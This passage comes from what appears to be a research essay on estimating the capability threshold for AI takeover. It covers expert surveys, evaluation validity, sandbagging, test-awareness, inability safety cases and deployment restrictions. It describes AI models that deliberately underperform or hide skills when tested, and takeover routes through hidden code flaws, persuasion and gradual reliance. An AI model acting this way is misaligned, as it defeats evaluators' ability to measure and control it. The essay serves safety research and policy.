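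| 2 | As good as a trusted friend | Three months | A leading expert |
| 3 | As good as a charismatic leader | Two years | The best human team |
| 4 | Better than any human | Ten years | Far beyond any team |

Suppose an expert's best guesses for levels 1 to 4 are 0.1, 2, 15 and 60 per cent. Her threshold for a 10 per cent chance then lies between levels 2 and 3. The survey's next question would be about the same AI with internet access and a bank account. If she now answers 1, 12, 40 and 80 per cent, the threshold lies between levels 1 and 2, so she thinks that restricting the AI to output raises the threshold by about one level.

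Given the problems in SaferAI's pilot, organisers could vary the order of the levels so that experts don't feel they must raise their estimate at each new level. They could also have separate groups exchange their reasons before anyone gives a final estimate, and publish each expert's estimates alongside the average. A second version, in which persuasion rises across the levels while technical skill stays fixed, would show whether the experts think one skill can make up for another.

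The survey should include questions whose answers the organisers will soon learn, such as the results of ongoing persuasion or uplift trials. An expert who is badly wrong about how people respond to an AI's advice over eight weeks deserves less trust when forecasting over ten years, though good predictions about a trial wouldn't prove that someone can make good predictions about a takeover.

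## Why do the estimates remain wide and unreliable?

Better survey questions would remove some of the disagreement among experts, but the experts would still be reasoning from weak evidence. Some errors in that evidence make the takeover threshold look too high, some make it look too low, and others only make the estimate less certain. Errors that make the threshold look too high are the most dangerous, because people may then trust an AI that is already capable enough to take over.

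Errors in measuring a model's capability matter as much as errors in estimating the threshold for takeover. Suppose takeover requires a skill level of 10, and a model whose true level is 9 scores only 6 on a test. The model then appears to be four levels below the threshold instead of one. For a company deciding whether to release the model, this is as bad as measuring it correctly but setting the threshold three levels too high.

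### How good is the evidence about dangerous abilities?

The most systematic check is the October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues, whose list of eight properties appeared earlier. They examined 19 studies, some of which covered more than one property, so they had 25 combinations of study and property to judge. Three of them rated each combination for three kinds of validity:

- *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. A model that identifies a question as part of a test may understand its situation, or may just remember the question from its training data.
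- *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property and not just a narrow part of it.
- *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the test.

The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. If a study received a single "insufficient" rating, its evidence was classed as speculative. Otherwise, it needed a rating of "reasonable" for at least two kinds of validity to count as strong evidence.

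No study had high external validity. Of the 25 final ratings for external validity, 24 were "proceed with caution" and one was "insufficient". Only two of the 75 individual ratings they were based on were "reasonable". The next table shows the overall grade for each property and the grade a stricter or more lenient rater would give it.

| Property | Studies | Grade | Stricter rater | More lenient rater |
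|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
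| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

These grades describe the evidence, not the probability that AI has the property. "Weakly plausible" means that the evidence suggests AI has the property but has serious limitations. If nobody had run a good persuasion test, persuasion would get a low grade even if AI were highly persuasive.

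The grade for persuasion comes from one randomised trial and one sabotage test with people working under time pressure. It omits the larger trials described earlier, which are stronger evidence that AI can persuade people in a short conversation. Those trials would do less to show that the effect holds outside experiments, because participants had so little at stake. Autonomous replication is graded "speculative" because one of its two studies reported that models could copy themselves, while the other found that they fell short on the necessary subtasks. An output-only AI doesn't need to replicate, so this grade hardly matters for its threshold.

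The models in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their age matters most for the findings on situational awareness. Three studies found evidence against models having it, including the only study in the review that counted as strong evidence. But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so the review's grade for situational awareness may already be out of date.

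The ratings also depended on judgement. All three raters agreed on 60 per cent of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. However, 79 per cent of their individual ratings were the middle option, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was 0.24 on one statistic that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, and 0.67 on another that is less distorted by lopsided ratings. The raters also used AI-written notes on each study's weaknesses, which may have made their judgements more alike.

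Low validity makes the threshold more uncertain but doesn't clearly raise or lower it. Uuk and colleagues think artificial tests may lead people to underestimate the risk. But most of the deception studies gave the model explicit prompts or strong guidance, which could make deception look more common than it is. Better research could reduce this error. The review recommends observing whether models deceive people instead of asking models about themselves, testing them in more realistic settings, and monitoring them after release.

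### Tests that nobody could responsibly run

Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity when testing for the most dangerous properties. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI adviser could get a minister to give up the power to overrule it. A realistic test needs a minister with real power who doesn't know about the test. If the AI succeeds, the researchers have caused the event they wanted to prevent. They could make the test safe by warning the minister or using imaginary powers, but the result would then be weaker evidence of what a minister would really do.

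The attack on the open-source maintainer, described earlier, was realistic because the project was real and the maintainer had not agreed to take part. For the same reasons, AISI could not responsibly repeat it a hundred times to find out how often maintainers give in.

Waiting for real incidents would not fill the gap either. Uuk and colleagues warn that people might not detect the most severe ones, might not be able to trace them to an AI, or might not recover from them.

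The capability threshold is uncertain because some steps on the route to takeover haven't been tested. The missing tests make the threshold look too high only if people mistake the lack of a demonstration for evidence that AI can't do something. Researchers can test the harmless early steps and make simulations more convincing, but they can't test the last step under real conditions, so some uncertainty will remain however much money goes into research.

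### How tests underestimate a model

A test can show the most a model can do only if researchers find the right prompts, tools and training. Finding them is called capability elicitation. When it is weak, the model looks less capable than it is, and the takeover threshold looks further away. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities written with over 100 conference participants, says current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual form. People discovered this only after the system's release.

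A model's ability also depends on how much computing power it can use to answer. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore be testing a weaker system than a wealthy user could run. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can test. Larger budgets and better access would reduce these errors, but evaluators still couldn't prove by searching that no better prompt exists.

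A model may also score too low because it deliberately underperforms, which is often called sandbagging. Models have done this in experiments where researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Sandbagging especially complicates estimates of the takeover threshold, because the threshold is defined for an AI that is trying to take over, and such an AI has a good reason to hide its skills.

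Suppose researchers think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous skill or to lack it. A model that has the skill and tries to use it passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and a model without it always fails. If a model with the skill would always try, one failure lowers the chance that the model has the skill from 50 to about 5 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a model with the skill would hide it, the chance that the model has the skill is still about 19 per cent after one failure. More failures can't lower it below about 17 per cent, because a model that is hiding its skill will keep failing.

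A model can underperform selectively if it knows when someone is testing it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental OpenAI training run. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models in general have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this makes reliable testing before release harder.

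A model that recognises a test might still do its best, but researchers can no longer assume that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Whether the model understands its situation or has only memorised the test makes little difference here, because either would let it change its behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues report that new methods have reduced this kind of behaviour but not eliminated it, and that penalising it can lead models to hide it. More research should help, but success may be hard to confirm, because a model that has stopped underperforming could produce the same results as one that has become better at hiding it.

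### How tests overestimate a model

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is, and therefore closer to the threshold. The test questions may have been in its training data, or it may find shortcuts that earn a high score without the skill being tested. METR got three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated such shortcuts.

A high benchmark score may also not predict how well a model performs in conversations with real people. Bengio and colleagues describe medical models that did well on benchmarks but still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs, yet they scored similarly on benchmarks to more reliable versions. An AI adviser that made such errors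 might lose the trust it needed, unless its users liked its manner and didn't check its answers.

Researchers can reduce these errors fairly easily by writing new questions, examining more closely how a model reached its answers, and running trials with real users. Until they do, the errors may partly offset underestimates from weak elicitation or sandbagging, but this offset is unreliable because the overestimates and underestimates can affect different skills. For example, a model could have memorised the answers to a coding test and be hiding its skill at persuasion.

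### A threshold that moves

Even perfect measurements of a model would not give a permanent threshold, because the threshold also depends on the people who use the AI and on its defences. In the earlier worked example, the output-only AI's threshold was −0.76 with 100 independent attempts. The table shows how much that threshold moves when one condition changes at a time. The numbers are again illustrative.

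| Change | New threshold |
|---|---|
| None | −0.76 |
| More users give the AI ten times as many attempts | −1.28 |
| People trust the AI more, which makes both human steps one unit easier | −1.05 |
| An independent check on answers stops 90 per cent of attempts | −0.13 |
| The defenders' own AI makes every step one unit harder | 0.24 |

Together, these changes move the threshold across a range of about 1.5 units, two to three times the effect of removing an AI's ability to act directly. An estimate that was right when published could therefore be badly wrong two years later, even for the same model.

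The number of users can grow quickly, their trust can grow with experience, and their ability to check answers may decline. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of using it. If people who review software or policy advice lose skill in the same way, the threshold for an AI adviser would fall without any improvement in the AI. One study of doctors is weak evidence for this, though. New habits could also raise the threshold, since some experiments have found that making users think slowly and deliberately counteracts some of the mental shortcuts behind automation bias.

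The performance of the defenders' own AI is the hardest condition to predict. That AI might find hidden flaws in code or challenge an adviser's claims. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie many applications, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. If the AI that writes an answer and the AI that checks it miss the same things, the check will stop far fewer than 90 per cent of attempts.

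Old estimates of the capability threshold will look too high if people have since come to use and trust AI more, and too low if defences have improved faster. Researchers can track these changes. An estimate would be more useful if researchers published it with their assumptions about the number of users, the checks in place and the defenders' tools, and set a date for repeating it.

### No past takeovers, and very rare people

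No AI has ever taken over, so estimates of the capability threshold can't be checked against a real case. The absence of a takeover also doesn't show where the threshold is, because past models may have been far below it, or close to it without trying to take over.

Without past cases, researchers have to extrapolate from models that are probably well below the threshold. Uuk and colleagues doubt that tests on today's text-based models will carry over reliably to future systems with different designs. They also cite an experiment in which models trained on a narrow task unexpectedly began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. If researchers can't predict the effects of a little extra training, their predictions about much more capable systems deserve even less confidence. The threshold could therefore be higher or lower than estimated, and research can calibrate only parts of the estimate,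 such as how often people accept flawed code.

Most persuasion trials report average effects, but an AI that needed a few devoted helpers would depend on the most receptive people among hundreds of millions, who may be extremely unusual. Suppose willingness to take a serious risk for an AI follows a bell curve, and only people at least five standard deviations above the average would take such a risk. That is about one person in 3.5 million, or 200 of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week. If the curve were 10 per cent wider, the number would be about 1,900. A trial with 7,000 participants would almost certainly include none of these people in either case, so researchers couldn't use it to tell the two curves apart.

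Trials that miss these people make the threshold look too high for routes that depend on willing helpers. The same trials also miss unusually alert people, such as the student who recognised malicious code and warned the maintainer. Such people could stop an attempt that would fool almost everyone else, so missing them makes the threshold look too low for routes where a single warning is enough to stop the AI.

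Larger samples would improve the estimates only slowly, because researchers would need about 3.5 million participants to expect even one person from the narrower curve. They could learn more by studying people who have already made large sacrifices for a fraudster or a cult, although human persuaders may not attract the same people as an AI. Akbulut and colleagues also say their work leaves open questions about the manipulation of groups and vulnerable people.

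### Can a failed test show that a model is below the threshold?

One reply to all this is that people don't need to know where the threshold is to know that a model is below it. If every route to takeover includes a step that the model can't do, the model can't take over. For a given model and skill s, let c(s) be the model's level, and let m(r, s) be the lowest level at which route r has any real chance of working. The model is below the threshold if every route r includes at least one skill s for which

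c(s) < m(r, s).

This is an inability argument, which developers can use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used".

The paper's example supports this claim with training that makes the model refuse forbidden requests. But a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and someone who modifies the model might remove the refusals. To argue that a model is unable to take over, researchers need evidence that it fails even when they have done everything they can to help it succeed. Underperformance is a serious threat to this argument because it looks just like inability.

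The argument is convincing for weak models. A program that loses track of a conversation after a few sentences can't secretly advise a government for years, whatever the exact threshold is. Even large errors in the test wouldn't change this conclusion, because such a program is so far below the necessary level.

It is harder to argue that current models would fail at a necessary step in an output-only takeover. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that AI systems did not have the capabilities for loss of control, partly because agents reliably failed at longer tasks. But people would carry out the long tasks for an output-only AI, so it wouldn't need that ability. It would still have to plan far ahead, which METR's tests measure only indirectly.

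Other skills can also be replaceable. For example, OpenAI's o3 showed weak theory of mind against a program, but it still out-persuaded humans when the targets were people. Similarly, a model with little persuasive skill might compensate with reliable expertise, or with so many users that it needed to persuade only the most receptive.

A more basic problem is that analysts may have missed some routes to takeover. Suppose an analyst is 95 per cent sure that a test result is right, 90 per cent sure that no other skill can replace the one the model lacks, and 80 per cent sure that the list of routes is complete. If these judgements are independent, the analyst can be only 68 per cent sure that the argument holds. The chance that the model is below the threshold may be higher, because the model might also be unable to complete a route the analyst missed. More testing could raise only the first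 figure. Analysts would have to look for substitute skills and new routes to raise the other two, and they could never be certain that they had found them all.

The argument for ruling out a takeover is strongest when it concerns a skill that every conceivable route needs. For an output-only AI, every route requires a person or system to act on its answers. People already act on the answers of today's models, since that is what the models are for, so this requirement can't rule out a takeover. Later steps, such as keeping control while people try to take it back, are harder, but researchers can't test them realistically.

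Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. If a model could plan only an eighth as far ahead as a takeover required, and this ability doubled every 3.6 months, as reported for METR's time horizons, its successors would reach the required level in about 11 months. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for each new model and whenever someone found a better way to use an old one.

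### Restricting an AI without knowing the threshold

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI's deployment context, affordances and permissions now, because nobody knows which capabilities loss of control would require. Before giving an AI internet access, for example, a company would ask whether the task needs it, list everything the access would make possible, and allow only what the task requires. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege.

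The main advantage is that an auditor can check directly whether a system has a bank account or can run its own code, without estimating how clever it is. The threshold is defined partly by deployment and defences, which people choose, so restricting deployment can raise it even if nobody knows its previous value. The restrictions also help against a model that hides its abilities in tests, because they apply however badly it performs.

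The approach helps less with a system that can already only produce output. The only things left to restrict are who may use the answers, for what purpose, and with what checks. A government could require a person to read any code before it is run, or forbid officials to use the same AI to both write and review a proposal. Rules like these could block the hidden-flaw route or make it harder.

Gradual reliance on a trusted adviser would be harder to prevent with these restrictions, because the AI needs no new permission to give good advice and no single answer marks the point where people depend on it too much. The restrictions also depend partly on human judgement, since the AI might persuade people to relax them. A company could reduce this risk by allowing only people who don't take advice from that AI to relax the restrictions.

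This approach also requires some estimate of the threshold, because restrictions cost money and make an AI less useful, and people have to decide how much of both to accept. It would make little sense to put a weak chatbot under the controls that a government might want for a system close to being able to take over. Song and colleagues note that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Until measurement improves, people who choose the restrictions are making a rough guess about the threshold. However, they can start with the least burdensome restrictions, such as withholding access that a task doesn't need, which are worthwhile across a wide range of guesses.
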